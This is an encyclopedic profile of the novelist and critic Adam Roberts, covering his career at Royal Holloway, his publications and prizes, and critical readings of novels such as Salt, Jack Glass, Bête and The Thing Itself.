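# Adam Roberts: science fiction novelist, critic and professor at Royal Holloway

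## Education, university post, publications and honours

Adam Charles Roberts (born 30 June 1965 in Croydon, London) is a British novelist, critic and parodist who works mainly in science fiction. He has taught English at Royal Holloway, University of London, since 1991 and holds a chair there in nineteenth-century literature. His novel *Jack Glass* (2012) won two prizes for the best science fiction novel of its year. His most substantial work of criticism is *The History of Science Fiction* (2006, expanded second edition 2016). Apart from one pair of detective novels, he has written no series of his own, and each book starts from a new premise.

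### Education and teaching

Roberts took a joint honours degree in English and Classics at the University of Aberdeen, then a PhD at Cambridge on the Victorian poet Robert Browning and the classics. According to his staff profile at Royal Holloway, he has worked in its English department since 1991. He had read science fiction widely as a boy, but his degrees did not cover it. He told Christos Callow (2013), in an interview for the magazine *Strange Horizons*, that a university job teaching the genre had been unlikely at the time, and that he found one teaching mainly the nineteenth century instead.

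An old author note, Hachette Australia's *Adam Roberts*, describes Roberts as a 36-year-old Senior Reader, a rank below professor. His age dates the note to about 2001. He was a professor by 2013, and in January 2026 Royal Holloway (2026) listed him as Head of the Department of English and Professor of 19th Century Literature.

He teaches creative writing and literature, mostly of the nineteenth century, and supervises doctoral students in both. According to The Crime Vault's author page *Adam Roberts*, from around 2013, he taught undergraduate creative writing classes and specialised in final-year projects in science fiction and fantasy.

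### Publications

In 2000, Gollancz published Roberts's *Salt*, a novel about two hostile colonies on a desert planet, and Routledge published his *Science Fiction*, a critical study of the genre. Accounts of his careers as a novelist and critic usually start with these two books, as does *Roberts, Adam* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, but his *Silk and Potatoes*, on contemporary Arthurian fantasy, had come out in 1998. A third book of 2000 was about the American Marxist critic Fredric Jameson.

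Ki Agency, which represents Roberts, lists 24 novels on its page *Adam Roberts*, from *Salt* to *Lake of Darkness* (2024). The bibliography in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, last updated in May 2025, lists the same 24. *Frankenstein Rex* (2026) brings the total to 25, which is also the figure Royal Holloway gave in January 2026. The staff profile is out of date and stops at twelve. Curtis Brown Creative's *Adam Roberts*, a biography from a writing school, gives 23 at a point when the bibliographies support 22, perhaps because somebody counted a novella or a parody as a novel. Roberts told Callow in 2013 that he had "lost count" and guessed he was on his fourteenth.

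The other kinds of book, as of late 2026, come to roughly this:

- between ten and thirteen novellas and other short books of fiction, depending on where one draws the line between a novella and a long story;
- three collections of stories, *Swiftly* (2004), *Adam Robots* (2013) and *Saint Rebor* (2014);
- nine book-length parodies, the last of them in 2013, most under pseudonyms such as A. R. R. R. Roberts and Don Brine;
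- eleven books of criticism and literary history on SF, fantasy and theory that he wrote alone, from *Silk and Potatoes* to *Fantasy: A Short History* (2025).

That last figure excludes his academic studies of Browning and Coleridge, a handbook for aspiring writers, a translation of Jules Verne's *Hector Servadac*, and two reference books on SF that he edited with three other scholars in 2009. It also excludes his reviews, which he still writes regularly. In September 2026 he reviewed Philip Hensher's history of the British novel in his Substack newsletter.

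### Prizes

Biographies written to sell books are a poor guide to Roberts's awards. Ki Agency says his fiction has been "nominated for and won numerous awards", and the list that follows includes the Arthur C. Clarke Award and the Kitschies' Red Tentacle. He has been a contender for both but has won neither. Curtis Brown Creative says *Purgatory Mount* (2021) was shortlisted for the Prometheus Award, but Locus' *2022 Prometheus Awards Winners* (2022), which covers books published in 2021, does not list it among the finalists.

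The fullest independent record is Science Fiction Awards Database's *Adam Roberts*, which on 5 August 2026 had 43 wins and nominations under his name. Five are wins. Twelve are placings in readers' polls, eleven of them run by the trade magazine *Locus*. The remaining entries, wins included, appear below under the year of the ceremony, which is normally the year after publication. (The BSFA prize for *Jack Glass* is therefore the "2012" award, although the announcement came on 31 March 2013.)

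| Year | Work | Prize | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | *Salt* | Arthur C. Clarke Award | Shortlist |
| 2005 | "Roads Were Burning" | British Fantasy Award, short fiction | Nominee |
| 2007 | *Gradisil* | Arthur C. Clarke Award | Shortlist |
| 2008 | *Gradisil* | Philip K. Dick Award | Finalist |
| 2009 | *Swiftly* | Sidewise Award, long form | Nominee |
| 2010 | *Yellow Blue Tibia* | Arthur C. Clarke Award | Shortlist |
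| 2010 | *Yellow Blue Tibia* | BSFA Award, novel | Shortlist |
| 2010 | *Yellow Blue Tibia* | John W. Campbell Memorial Award | Finalist |
| 2011 | *New Model Army* | John W. Campbell Memorial Award | Finalist |
| 2011 | Review of *The Wheel of Time* | BSFA Award, non-fiction | Shortlist |
| 2012 | *By Light Alone* | BSFA Award, novel | Shortlist |
| 2013 | *Jack Glass* | BSFA Award, novel | Won |
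| 2013 | *Jack Glass* | John W. Campbell Memorial Award | Won |
| 2013 | *Jack Glass* | The Kitschies, Red Tentacle | Shortlist |
| 2014 | "Tollund" | Sidewise Award, short form | Nominee |
| 2015 | *Bête* | John W. Campbell Memorial Award | Finalist |
| 2015 | *Sibilant Fricative* | British Fantasy Award, non-fiction | Nominee |
| 2016 | *The Thing Itself* | John W. Campbell Memorial Award | Second (tie) |
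| 2016 | *The Thing Itself* | The Kitschies, Red Tentacle | Shortlist |
| 2016 | *Rave and Let Die* | BSFA Award, non-fiction | Won |
| 2018 | *Wells at the World's End* (blog posts) | BSFA Award, non-fiction | Shortlist |
| 2019 | *Publishing the Science Fiction Canon* | BSFA Award, non-fiction | Shortlist |
| 2019 | "Between Nine and Eleven" | Seiun Award, translated story | Nominee |
| 2020 | *H. G. Wells: A Literary Life* | BSFA Award, non-fiction | Shortlist |
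| 2021 | *It's the End of the World* | BSFA Award, non-fiction | Won |
| 2021 | *It's the End of the World* | British Fantasy Award, non-fiction | Nominee |
| 2022 | *Purgatory Mount* | BSFA Award, novel | Shortlist |
| 2023 | *The This* | BSFA Award, novel | Shortlist |
| 2026 | *Fantasy: A Short History* | BSFA Award, long non-fiction | Shortlist |
| 2026 | *Fantasy: A Short History* | Mythopoeic Scholarship Award, myth and fantasy studies | Won |
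| 2026 | *Salt* | Prometheus Hall of Fame | Finalist |

A jury gives the Clarke Award to the best SF novel first published in the United Kingdom in the previous year. The Sci-Fi-London film festival, the Science Fiction Foundation and the British Science Fiction Association (BSFA) nominate the judges. The winner gets an engraved bookend and a sum in pounds equal to the number of the year. *Salt*, Roberts' first novel, faced strong competition. Locus' *2001 Clarke Award Shortlist* (2001) also includes China Miéville's *Perdido Street Station* and Octavia Butler's *Parable of the Talents*.

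The BSFA Awards, by contrast, are decided by a vote of members of the association and of Eastercon, the national SF convention (British Science Fiction Association, 2026). These voters have shortlisted Roberts twelve times, seven times for non-fiction and five times for novels.

The John W. Campbell Memorial Award, named after the American magazine editor, was given by a small jury to the best SF novel of the year in English. The award's own record, the Center for the Study of Science Fiction's *The John W. Campbell Memorial Award*, lists Roberts's *Jack Glass* as the 2013 winner, ahead of Terry Bisson's *Any Day Now*, and *The Thing Itself* as tied for second place in 2016 with Linda Nagata's *Going Dark*. Roberts did better with this jury than with any other, reaching its list of finalists five times in seven years. After criticism of the associations of Campbell's name, the organisers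 promised to rename the award, but nobody has presented it since 2019.

Juries decide three of the smaller prizes. The Philip K. Dick Award is for SF first published in paperback in the United States, the Sidewise Award is for alternate history, and the Kitschies are for speculative books that raise the tone of the genre, with the Red Tentacle going to a novel. Members of the British Fantasy Society decided the British Fantasy Awards until 2012, when juries took over. Japanese convention-goers vote for the Seiun Awards.

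The two prizes new to the list in 2026 come from American societies. The Mythopoeic Society's award in myth and fantasy studies is for scholarly books on those genres or on other writers in the tradition of the Inklings, the Oxford circle of J. R. R. Tolkien and C. S. Lewis. The society's *2026 Winners Press Release* (2026) names *Fantasy: A Short History* as the winner. *Salt* was eligible for the Prometheus Hall of Fame, which honours works at least twenty years old that dramatise the conflict between liberty and power, but it lost to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, according to the Libertarian Futurist Society's *LFS announces 46th Prometheus awards winners* (2026).

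The Hugo and the Nebula, the best-known American awards, do not appear in Roberts's record at all. When Callow asked him why in 2013, he attributed this to a "vanishingly small American profile", since almost none of his novels had found a publisher in the United States. Prizes in general puzzled him. He thought *New Model Army* and *By Light Alone* were the books in which he had done what he set out to do, but that they had fared badly. Each has a single entry in the record. He said *Jack Glass* did less with the genre than those two.

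### Fellowships, lectures and a conference

The Royal Society of Literature elected Roberts a fellow in 2018, and the H. G. Wells Society made him a vice-president the same year. He gave the second annual Tolkien Lecture at Pembroke College, Oxford, in May 2014, on women in *The Lord of the Rings*. He also chaired the judges of the 2022 Orwell Prize for Fiction, which is for political novels, and served on juries for the World Fantasy Awards, the Kitschies and the James White Award for unpublished stories.

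The University of Lincoln held the first academic conference on Roberts's work on 5 April 2013. It was called New Genre Army, a play on *New Model Army*. Roberts told Callow that his education had taught him that the author is dead, so he would be attending as a kind of zombie.

### Royal Holloway's case for his influence

British universities must show government assessors that their research has effects outside academia. For the 2014 assessment, Royal Holloway submitted a case study on Roberts called Royal Holloway's *Science Fiction*. It starts from an argument he makes throughout his criticism, that readers value SF as genre fiction but not as literature, partly because SF writers have taken the genre too seriously and abandoned the irony, parody and satire of Swift and Voltaire. According to the case study, his novels restore these elements. The university claimed that Roberts had changed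 how the public sees SF, given the genre cultural standing, and brought money into publishing through his sales.

The evidence for the first claim is mostly very favourable reviews. The *Scotsman* thought *By Light Alone* more memorable, sentence by sentence, than much serious fiction, and recalled that the American novelist Kim Stanley Robinson had wanted *Yellow Blue Tibia* to win the Man Booker Prize. But reviews are only indirect evidence of what the public thinks. The evidence for the document's boldest statement, that *Yellow Blue Tibia* "has spawned a new genre", Soviet Noir, is one blogger's review of one later novel, Peter Higgins's *Wolfhound Century*.

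The document is also unreliable on facts that are easy to check. It dates *By Light Alone* to 2008 instead of 2011. It lists a BSFA shortlisting for Roberts's *The History of Science Fiction* and a Prometheus shortlisting for his *Gradisil*, but neither is in the awards database.

The evidence for his standing in the genre includes 235,000 views of his blog Punkadiddle, about 5,500 reader ratings on the website Goodreads since 2008, and frequent appearances on BBC radio, though these measure attention more than influence. The university added that the artist Heman Chong had designed covers based on two of the novels and that a band called Cave had recorded a song named "Adam Roberts".

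Sales are the strongest evidence in the university's submission, and his publisher could confirm them. A typical Roberts novel sold between 10,000 and 25,000 copies in the United Kingdom. Gollancz had sold 496,000 copies of his books in all, including 150,000 of *The Soddit*, his parody of *The Hobbit*. About 30% of the total therefore came from one parody rather than the formally experimental science fiction that the university mainly praised, although the submission also argued for bringing parody back into the genre.

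## Novels that each test one idea

Most of Roberts's novels are thought experiments. He changes one condition of the world and works out what would follow for the people who live there. In *Polystom* (2003), the planets share a single atmosphere instead of being separated by vacuum. In *The Snow* (2004), snow falls until it lies three miles deep. In *Land of the Headless* (2007), a religious state beheads its criminals but keeps their minds running on computers attached to their spines. John Clute, who wrote the entry on Roberts in *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, thinks each experiment "exhausts" its setting and leaves little room for a sequel.

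In FactorDaily's *Adam Roberts interview*, Roberts recalled that the SF he read as a small boy in the early 1970s was mostly short stories, and that these tended to be thought experiments whose characters were there to serve the idea. Critics have since complained that the characters in his own novels do much the same.

Roberts told Callow (2013) that making every book different had not begun as a strategy. He said he gets bored quickly, and the prospect of writing one story across ten volumes filled him with "a kind of horror". He also thought SF was so varied that it would be a shame to keep to one part of it. He agreed that a series is easier to write and sells better, and thought his publishers might have been happier with one.

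He also said that the genre is now so old, and so much of it is in print, that a writer with a new idea will usually find that several people have already used it. Some writers don't run into this problem because they haven't read the earlier stories. Roberts has read a great many of them, and he said that almost everything he writes is in dialogue with them, though he wasn't sure that the results worked. In Publishers Weekly's *Murder in Space* (2013), he described his usual method as taking the conventions of SF and giving them a "creative swerve". So in a typical novel, Roberts is arguing with an older book, or a type of book, as well as exploring the changed condition.

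The main exceptions to Roberts's rule against sequels are two novels about a detective called Alma, *The Real-Town Murders* (2017) and *By the Pricking of Her Thumb* (2018). They are set in a near future in which virtual reality threatens to take over everyday life. Roberts also wrote *Haven* (2018) for The Aftermath, a shared-world series by several authors.

### *Salt*

In Roberts's first novel, two groups of settlers reach a planet covered in sodium chloride, with chlorine in the air and much less water than they had expected. The people of Senaar are devout and live in a military hierarchy under a uniformed ruler, Barlei. The people of Als have no laws, property or official leaders. A computer draws up their work rota, and everyone takes a turn at every job. Their men and women do not form lasting couples, and mothers bring up the children without the fathers. Barlei and Petja, an Alsist,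 narrate alternate chapters.

The two colonies' answers to the chlorine show how Roberts builds a world. Surgeons in Senaar cut away much of a person's sinuses and put in a filter, apparently derived from coral, which the nose rinses with mucus. Alsists wear a mask round the neck like a pendant, and it leaps up to the face when its sensor detects chlorine. After a while, wearers breathe in through the mouth by reflex when they feel it touch their lips. Senaar alters its people's bodies to suit the planet, while the Alsists use a tool. *Salt Revisited* (Briardene Books, 2025), a reassessment of the novel after 25 years, uses these devices to explain why readers of hard SF, the branch of the genre most careful about its science, have sometimes complained about Roberts's calculations. He wants his inventions to be plausible, but he chooses them to fit the theme rather than laying down physical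 rules first and seeing what story they allow.

Michael Grossberg's *Hall of Fame Finalist Review*, written for the Libertarian Futurist Society, gives the fullest account of the plot. Petja goes to Senaar to try to make peace. Barlei later wonders whether he should have held him hostage, but decides it would have been pointless because he wrongly believes that Alsists care only for themselves. Rhoda, a Senaarian diplomat, then leads a mission to Als, where the visitors are upset that nobody meets them or asks for their passports.

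Petja and Rhoda argue about freedom. Petja says that a law makes people want to break it. The state then needs police to stop them, prisons for those who succeed, and eventually a way of thinking in which nobody can imagine the opposite of the law. Als has no law and so needs none of this. Rhoda replies that the Alsists are slaves to their own urges. She believes the greatest freedom is freedom from the self, which people find in service and worship. Neither really answers the other, because by freedom Petja means that nobody gives him orders and Rhoda means release from selfishness.

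The shooting starts about halfway through the book. Petja, at first the gentler and more poetic of the two men, becomes the charismatic leader of a terrorist campaign. During a battle he finds that he wants the people fighting beside him to stop being people and become "mere extensions of me". Alsists object to owning anything, so he is disgusted with himself for wanting this. Barlei feels no such disgust and goes on justifying the war and rewriting its history. A third character, who has met both men, has the last word.

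Most critics compare *Salt* with Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Dispossessed* (1974), in which an anarchist society on a moon faces a capitalist one on the planet below. Grossberg thinks both authors balance the two sides while preferring the anarchists. He is a libertarian, and Senaar reminds him of the United States at its most statist, with rhetoric about liberty hiding government control. Christian Sauve, in *Salt, Adam Roberts*, calls the same colony "ultra-capitalist fundamentalists".

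### *On*, *Gradisil*, *Yellow Blue Tibia* and *By Light Alone*

In *On* (2001), gravity has turned sideways, making the Earth's surface a bottomless cliff where people scrape a living on ledges. Clute finds the explanation for this change thin and thinks the novel has the same faults as *Salt*.

*Gradisil* (2006) has a more hopeful premise. Inventors build craft that can climb the Earth's magnetic field from the poles into orbit, and well-to-do people who dislike governments go to live up there. They soon free themselves from American control. Clute objects that a simplistic family story gets in the way of the political experiment, and that Roberts says little about the troubled Earth his settlers depend on. The writer at Briardene Books read the novel as both an appreciation and a critique of earlier stories about colonising space, and remembered it best for its endless new ways of describing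 the view from orbit. Sauve, who prefers hard SF and had high hopes for this novel, called it "interestingly flawed".

*Yellow Blue Tibia* (2009) opens in 1946, when Stalin orders a group of Soviet SF writers to invent an outside enemy to keep the population frightened now that the war is over. They come up with a UFO conspiracy that ends in a disaster at Chernobyl. Forty years later, a reactor at Chernobyl melts down. The narrator seems to die there, then wakes in front of a steel, robot-like Stalin who may be an alien. For most of the book, the reader cannot tell whether the writers' story has come true or somebody is acting it out. The novel is much funnier than the earlier ones.

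In *By Light Alone* (2011), human hair can turn sunlight into food. This ends hunger in a way, but Roberts is more interested in what happens to the poor when they no longer need to eat. If people can live on sunlight, nobody has to pay them enough to buy food. Eating becomes a luxury, and the rich shave their heads to show that they can afford it. Clute calls the book a satire that "savages this world".

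### *Jack Glass*

*Jack Glass* (2012) is the novel that did best with prize juries, and probably the most intricate. Roberts wanted to combine the "Golden Ages" of SF and crime fiction. In SF the phrase usually means the American magazine fiction of about 1940, with its rockets and its confidence that humanity would spread to the stars. In crime fiction it means the puzzle mysteries of the 1920s and 1930s, by writers such as Agatha Christie and Dorothy L. Sayers.

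Roberts began with the murder-mystery puzzle, which in its standard version has a dozen suspects and reveals the least likely of them as the murderer. He told Publishers Weekly that he could think of only two variations earlier writers hadn't tried. In one, the reader would be the murderer, and Roberts was still working out how to write that. In the other, the author names the murderer on the first page and the ending still comes as a surprise. He decided to do this three times in a row. A narrator who goes by "doctorwatson" explains at the start that Jack Glass committed all the murders, and that the three parts will be a prison story, a whodunit and a locked-room mystery, without saying which is which. As The Book Smugglers' *8 Rated Books* (2013) puts it, the reader has to find out how and why.

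The novel is set in the solar system some centuries from now. Trillions of people live there, most of them in flimsy bubbles drifting through space with barely enough to stay alive. A few rich clans run everything under the Ulanov family, who took power after three catastrophic wars and keep it through a ferocious legal code.

In the first part, the authorities have sealed seven convicts inside a small asteroid, where they must hollow out a place to live with poor tools. The strongest take the best food and the most room. Jack, whom the others know as Jac, has no legs and comes last in everything. He quietly collects pieces of glass. Then violence breaks out, and he escapes using the glass and the body of one of his victims.

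In the second and longest part, Jack is on Earth under the name of Iago, serving the two daughters of the powerful Argent clan. Somebody kills a servant in seemingly impossible circumstances, and the younger daughter, Diana, who loves detective stories, sets out to solve the case. Her sister, a physicist, is trying to explain the "Champagne Supernovae", exploding stars that release far more energy than they should and are a real puzzle in astronomy. In the third part, "The Impossible Gun", Jack and Diana are on the run across the solar system.

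Both investigations lead to a way of travelling faster than light, discovered by a scientist called McAuley, who is now dead. The huge explosions happen when a civilisation uses this discovery, and every earlier civilisation that made it has destroyed itself. Jack kills to keep it from being used. This is the novel's thought experiment, and Roberts hides it behind the murders until well into the second part.

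The case against Jack's decision to suppress the new drive is strong. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Jack Glass*, the drive offers people hope of escape from a stagnant and brutal regime. It would also make possible a bomb that could destroy whole planets. Jack has been a prisoner of that regime, and his decision keeps everyone else trapped under the Ulanovs. John Clute, reviewing the novel for *Strange Horizons* in 2012, concluded that Jack breaks out of one prison after another but is finally "on the side of prison". Clute compared him to a zookeeper and a farmer. Iago's surname may be Prytherch, which would give him the name of the stubborn Welsh hill farmer in R. S. Thomas's poems who keeps his animals alive through bad winters. Clute saw nothing in how people behave in the novel to suggest that their keeper should let them go. But Jack decides for trillions of people without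 asking any of them, just as the Ulanovs do.

The subtitle is *A Golden Age Story*, and Clute noticed that the phrase appears only once in the text, when the characters first hear that faster-than-light travel may be possible. In the older SF that Roberts is imitating, this news would have been the start of the adventure.

### *Purgatory Mount*

*Purgatory Mount* (2021) borrows a structure from Dante's *Divine Comedy*, a journey through hell, purgatory and heaven in which purgatory is a mountain. The novel opens and closes light years from Earth, on a starship commanded by people who hardly age. They are approaching a planet with an enormous, obviously artificial conical mountain. The middle of the book is a satire about a near-future America where nerve poisons have destroyed people's memories. Dante also writes about forgetting, since the souls who reach the top of his mountain drink from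 the river Lethe, which takes away the memory of sin. *Paul Di Filippo Reviews Purgatory Mount by Adam Roberts* (2021) described the book as a fusion of two of Roberts's modes.

### The case against the novels

Clute's encyclopedia entry contains the best-known criticism of Roberts's fiction. Reviewers of *Salt* complained of "excesses of diagrammatic clarity" and of protagonists who were neither rounded nor likeable, and Clute found the same traits in *On*. He finds the worlds remote, and even in the later, better novels he feels he is watching events through "a distancing lens". He does not see all of this as failure. He writes of "faults, or characteristics", and places Roberts in the tradition of scientific romance, the older British speculative fiction of H. G. Wells, whose readers do not expect an inventor hero to save the planet at the end.

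A critic writing in Big Other's *Learning to read Adam Roberts* (2011) admired Roberts's non-fiction but could not believe in his novels' premises or characters, and thought their plots "an exercise in artificiality".

*Salt* is diagrammatic, in that almost everything in Senaar has its opposite in Als, down to the breathing equipment. But a reader could not predict from this pattern that Petja would discover he would like to own people. Grossberg takes Senaar for an overgrown state while Sauve takes it for capitalism run wild, so the design cannot be all that tidy. It is harder to call the book likeable. Barlei is a self-deceiving tyrant, Petja is not easy company, and David Langford, in a review titled *Salt*, called the book "skilful, intense, gloomy". The complaint about distance is weaker here, because both men speak in the first person. *Adam Roberts: Salt On Stone*, an early blog post,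 rated *Salt* and *Stone* (2002) well above *On* because it found the first-person books more focused and engaging.

The stronger criticism of *Jack Glass* is that it feels distant. SFcrowsnest's *Jack Glass by Adam Roberts (book review)* judged it clever but "a little too distanced and mechanical" to enjoy. Jack Deighton, in *Jack Glass by Adam Roberts*, thought the second and third parts had too much game-playing and that the book lacked the cosiness of traditional detective stories. Even Clute, who admired the book, wrote that Roberts "is not a warm teller of tales". The criticism of the characters is weaker. Clute pointed out that readers side with Jack almost at once, even though he is a murderer, because he plainly wants something. Deighton could not see why the novel had won a prize, but he thought Roberts showed Diana growing up "very well".

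It also had passionate admirers. Alexander (2012), in *Mystery Murdered*, called it "perfectly plotted, winningly worded". Di Filippo (2012), in *Paul Di Filippo reviews Adam Roberts*, thought the combination of the two Golden Ages succeeded "superbly". In his 2021 review, he described Roberts's work in general as heartfelt, with a tragic sense of life, which is close to the opposite of detached.

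Some defenders accept the description but dispute that it is a fault. The American editor Lou Anders, quoted in Gizmodo's *Discover the king of high concept science fiction story*, said that Roberts likes narrators who have reason to lie and protagonists whose values clash with the reader's. He thought that SF readers, unlike mystery readers, were often not used to this. Farah Mendlesohn, in *Adam Roberts, The Disassociated Hero*, conceded that one could reasonably find Roberts's stiff, self-declaredly rational characters much less interesting than his worlds. But she argued that critics who complain about character in SF may be looking at relations between individuals when the real subject is a person's relation to a society. Her argument works well for *Salt* but less well for *Jack Glass*, where so much depends on whether the reader trusts one man.

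Roberts defends his novels as ironic. He told Callow that SF represents the world without reproducing it, which he regards as an ironic way of making art. He admitted that some of his early novels were "very dour and very grim", but liked to think that they were so ironically. He also thinks that a work that is too harmonious and finished tends to "fall dead from the page", so a writer has to find ways of messing it up. He said that plenty of other people write novels for readers who want one that is easy to like. He thought that his taste in SF was perhaps too eccentric for most fans of the genre, or else that his books were simply bad, and that it was hard to know which.

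Irony is a good explanation for the coldness, but not for the flat characters. In the same interview, Roberts said that characterisation in SF is often pedestrian partly because its writers are suspicious of irony. His critics found the same weakness in his own work, even though he uses plenty of irony.

The account at Briardene Books is more convincing, because it allows for change. The critic there reread part of *Salt* and found the voice familiar but constrained, and the descriptions of the planet a little flat. The prose loosened from *Gradisil* onwards, and comedy became much more prominent after *Yellow Blue Tibia*. On this view, Roberts keeps returning to love and war as if he wanted readers to feel deeply about them, but never quite gives up his ironic distance. SF is mostly an earnest genre, and its readers took more than a decade to get used to him, though some never will. A reviewer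 of *The Real-Town Murders* for The New Atlantis, who ranks several of Roberts's books among the finest SF novels of the millennium, thought his habit of suddenly changing direction would always be too much for many people.

### *Frankenstein Rex*

Roberts's latest novel, *Frankenstein Rex*, came out in Britain in mid-October 2026. Its publisher, Gollancz, gives the date as 15 October, and on the 16th Roberts announced in his newsletter that it had been published "today. Or yesterday, I don't know", a joke on the opening of Camus's *The Outsider*. The bookseller Angus & Robertson lists 25 February 2027, but only for the ebook in Australia. No reviews seem to have appeared by early December 2026, so what follows relies on Roberts and his publisher.

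In *Frankenstein Rex*, Roberts (2026) supposes that Frankenstein's creature was real and is still alive. The creature in Mary Shelley's novel is stronger than any human being and learns extraordinarily fast, and Roberts reasons that if he also could not die, he would by now be king of the world. Roberts puts his palace on the summit of Mount Elbrus in the Caucasus, because Shelley's subtitle is *The Modern Prometheus* and Elbrus is where Zeus chained Prometheus for giving people fire. The creature's World State is broadly based on the single world government that Wells wanted, with the addition of a large secret police on Soviet lines. At the start of the book an English assassin tries to kill him, in the manner of Geoffrey Household's thriller *Rogue Male* (1939).

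According to Gollancz, people take the creature's height and terrible face as signs of power and want that power on their side, and within a few years he has conquered Europe. His subjects think he is immortal, but he realises he is dying and reopens Frankenstein's research to make himself an heir. The publisher presents the novel as an argument that tyrants such as Hitler and Stalin were ordinary men, although Roberts's tyrant is eight feet tall and made from corpses.

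## Machine minds in the novels, and his remarks on machine writing

The plot of Roberts's *Bête* (2014) depends on doubt about whether talking animals have minds. Few readers have that doubt about Mary Shelley's creature, because he speaks so well. In *The Thing Itself* (2016), Roberts is more interested in whether a mind could get past the limits of human perception. In *New Model Army* (2010) and *The This* (2022), he imagines people who merge their minds with other people's. These questions are separate, since a machine might know a great deal without being conscious, and people might lose themselves in a group mind made up only of humans.

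### *Bête*

In a near-future England, green activists creep round farms at night injecting computer chips into the heads of livestock, and the animals start to talk. People call them bêtes, the French for beasts. Graham Penhaligon, a dairy farmer who does his own butchering, is about to shoot a cow with a bolt gun when it begs him not to.

The cow argues its case well, telling Graham that it is conscious and that the European Supreme Court is about to recognise animals like it as intelligent beings. "Won't you at least Turing-test me?" it asks. In the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine passes if a person exchanging written messages with it can't tell it from a human. The cow also quotes the Smiths' song "Meat Is Murder". Niall Alexander, in Reactor's *Eternal Treblinka of the Spotless Soul* (2014), thought the quotation was a mistake and part of the reason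 Graham pulls the trigger.

Graham answers that he is talking to the chip and not to the cow, as Nick Hubble explains in *Bête by Adam Roberts* in the *Los Angeles Review of Books*. That would make killing this cow no different from killing any other, but it leaves open whether the chip is conscious, in which case somebody other than the cow is speaking. Denying that anybody is speaking requires a stronger claim. Andy Sawyer, reviewing the novel for *Strange Horizons*, quotes a version of that claim from the opening pages, in which the talking animals are just "algorithms with a database of authentic-sounding phrases".

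The case for the animals grows stronger as the novel goes on. According to Deighton, the chips at first recite stock animal-rights propaganda, but they soon become AIs and keep developing, so a sceptic could be right about the earliest talking cows and wrong about the later ones. One herd takes over the farm where Graham's son works and hires a human secretary to sign the lease, which the cows can't do with hooves. The animals talk to one another over wireless internet, and the cows particularly enjoy annoying Graham. Two of them tell him that humans help them out of guilt, drawing out their m's until he suspects they are making fun of him. Prepared phrases alone would make this kind of teasing hard, because the teaser needs some idea of what will annoy him. A sceptic could still reply that a program might work this out without being conscious or enjoying the joke.

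Soon after the opening scene, the court gives the talking animals the same rights as people, and Graham becomes a minor celebrity as the last man to kill one legally. He still treats them as meat, though, and travels the country as a freelance butcher, cutting out their tongues and giving cancer of the tongue as his excuse.

He also has an argument that doesn't depend on the chips. Speciesism, he says, is "just another way of saying I like the taste of bacon". He assumes his readers eat meat too, and tells them that what they dislike is his manner. An ordinary cow can suffer, so anyone who eats beef but objects to this killing has to explain why speech makes such a difference.

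The American critic Alan Jacobs, who became a friend of Roberts through admiring his work, listed the subjects of *Bête* in The New Atlantis, including the problem of other minds and "what the Turing test can't do". Everyone in the novel can hear that the cows talk well, so more conversation won't settle the disagreement. Sawyer suggests that people might act without settling it, as in Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the loss from wrongly disbelieving would be so great. They could choose to believe that the animals may have souls, because wrongly killing a cow may be murder, while wrongly sparing one only means losing some beef.

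In the novel, though, the bet is less one-sided, because the animals would be just as dangerous if they weren't conscious. The novelist Christopher Priest, in *His Beast Yet*, pointed out that words give the animals the power of persuasion and that they are soon in charge. A deer bites through the tendon in Graham's heel, and rats film themselves attacking him. By the last third of the book there is an Ebola-like epidemic and open war between animals and people.

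Graham eventually accepts a chip himself, although nobody has out-argued him. He has fallen in love with Anne, who runs a boarding house and dies of cancer. Her talking cat, Cincinnatus, offers him the chip from its brain, which would give him its memories of her. He refuses, then changes his mind after the army locks him up in Reading Gaol on suspicion of helping the animals. To get the chip, he has to kill the cat. This needn't mean he now believes the cat was conscious, since he could want the chip's recordings of Anne even if he thought it was only a recording device. But as Hubble points out, the chip will change Graham's own consciousness, and the Graham who addresses the reader early in the novel turns out not to be Graham. Now that he has a chip, he can no longer separate a creature from its chip the way he did with the cow.

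Sawyer thought that Roberts never quite resolved the dilemma, but that the novel might be his best so far. John Clute, in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, ranks it with *Jack Glass* as Roberts's most accomplished novels. Priest found the plot fairly predictable. Hubble reads the book as less about machines than about men who forget that they are animals. In prison, Graham tells himself a version of the Oedipus story in which the Sphinx says that a man matures only when he walks on four legs.

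### *The Thing Itself*

In *The Thing Itself*, Roberts supposes that Immanuel Kant was right that people never perceive the world as it is in itself, and that somebody finds a way round this limit. Kant argued in his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that space and time are the forms in which human beings perceive things, and that cause is one of twelve categories the mind uses to order them. We therefore always perceive objects in places and one event leading to another, and we can't know whether the "thing in itself" has places or causes at all.

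The main story starts at an Antarctic research station, in homage to John Carpenter's film *The Thing* (1982). Roy Curtius, one of the two astrophysicists there, is a computer enthusiast who says Kant has given him the answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why such a large universe shows no sign of aliens. He knocks out his colleague Charles Gardner, leaves him on the ice and performs an experiment that seems to put both men in touch with the thing in itself, which is horrifying.

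Other strands explore the idea in other centuries. Kevin Power, in Strange Horizons, describes a seventeenth-century waif who can alter reality by thinking, a far-future utopia built on "Applied Kant", and a war in which people travel a short way back in time and then fade into ghosts. Time travel follows fairly naturally from the premise. If time is part of how we perceive, someone who gets past perception may not have to stay in the present.

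Kant was writing about human perception, and he thought we could not tell whether other thinking beings perceive under the same conditions. A computer might be such a being. Jacobs took up this possibility in The New Atlantis after discussing the novel in Cambridge with Roberts, the writer Francis Spufford and the theologian Rowan Williams. He imagined a computer far more intelligent than people announcing that something beyond space and time conditions both, something one might call God. Scientists might rethink their atheism, or treat the announcement as a bug and fix it in the next version.

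Jacobs then supposed that they came to trust the machine, and that it told them this ground of being was active everywhere in a way best described as love. They would need to know what the machine meant by love and whether people mean the same thing. Finally, the machine might offer them a more direct encounter with the ground of being, but warn that it would be disorienting, probably very painful and possibly fatal. Jacobs wondered how many would accept, and why.

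Nobody could check such a report. People can go through a computer's proof of a theorem line by line, but they would be consulting this machine because their own perception is limited. One commenter on the post asked how much of our culture would have leaked into the machine during its development. A computer that had learned from human writing would have encountered the words "God" and "love" many times, so its use of them would be weak evidence that it had found anything. Others wondered whether a vastly intelligent computer could put what it knew into English at all. One replied that machine-learning systems already encoded pictures and words as points in spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which was very useful but almost impossible for people to interpret.

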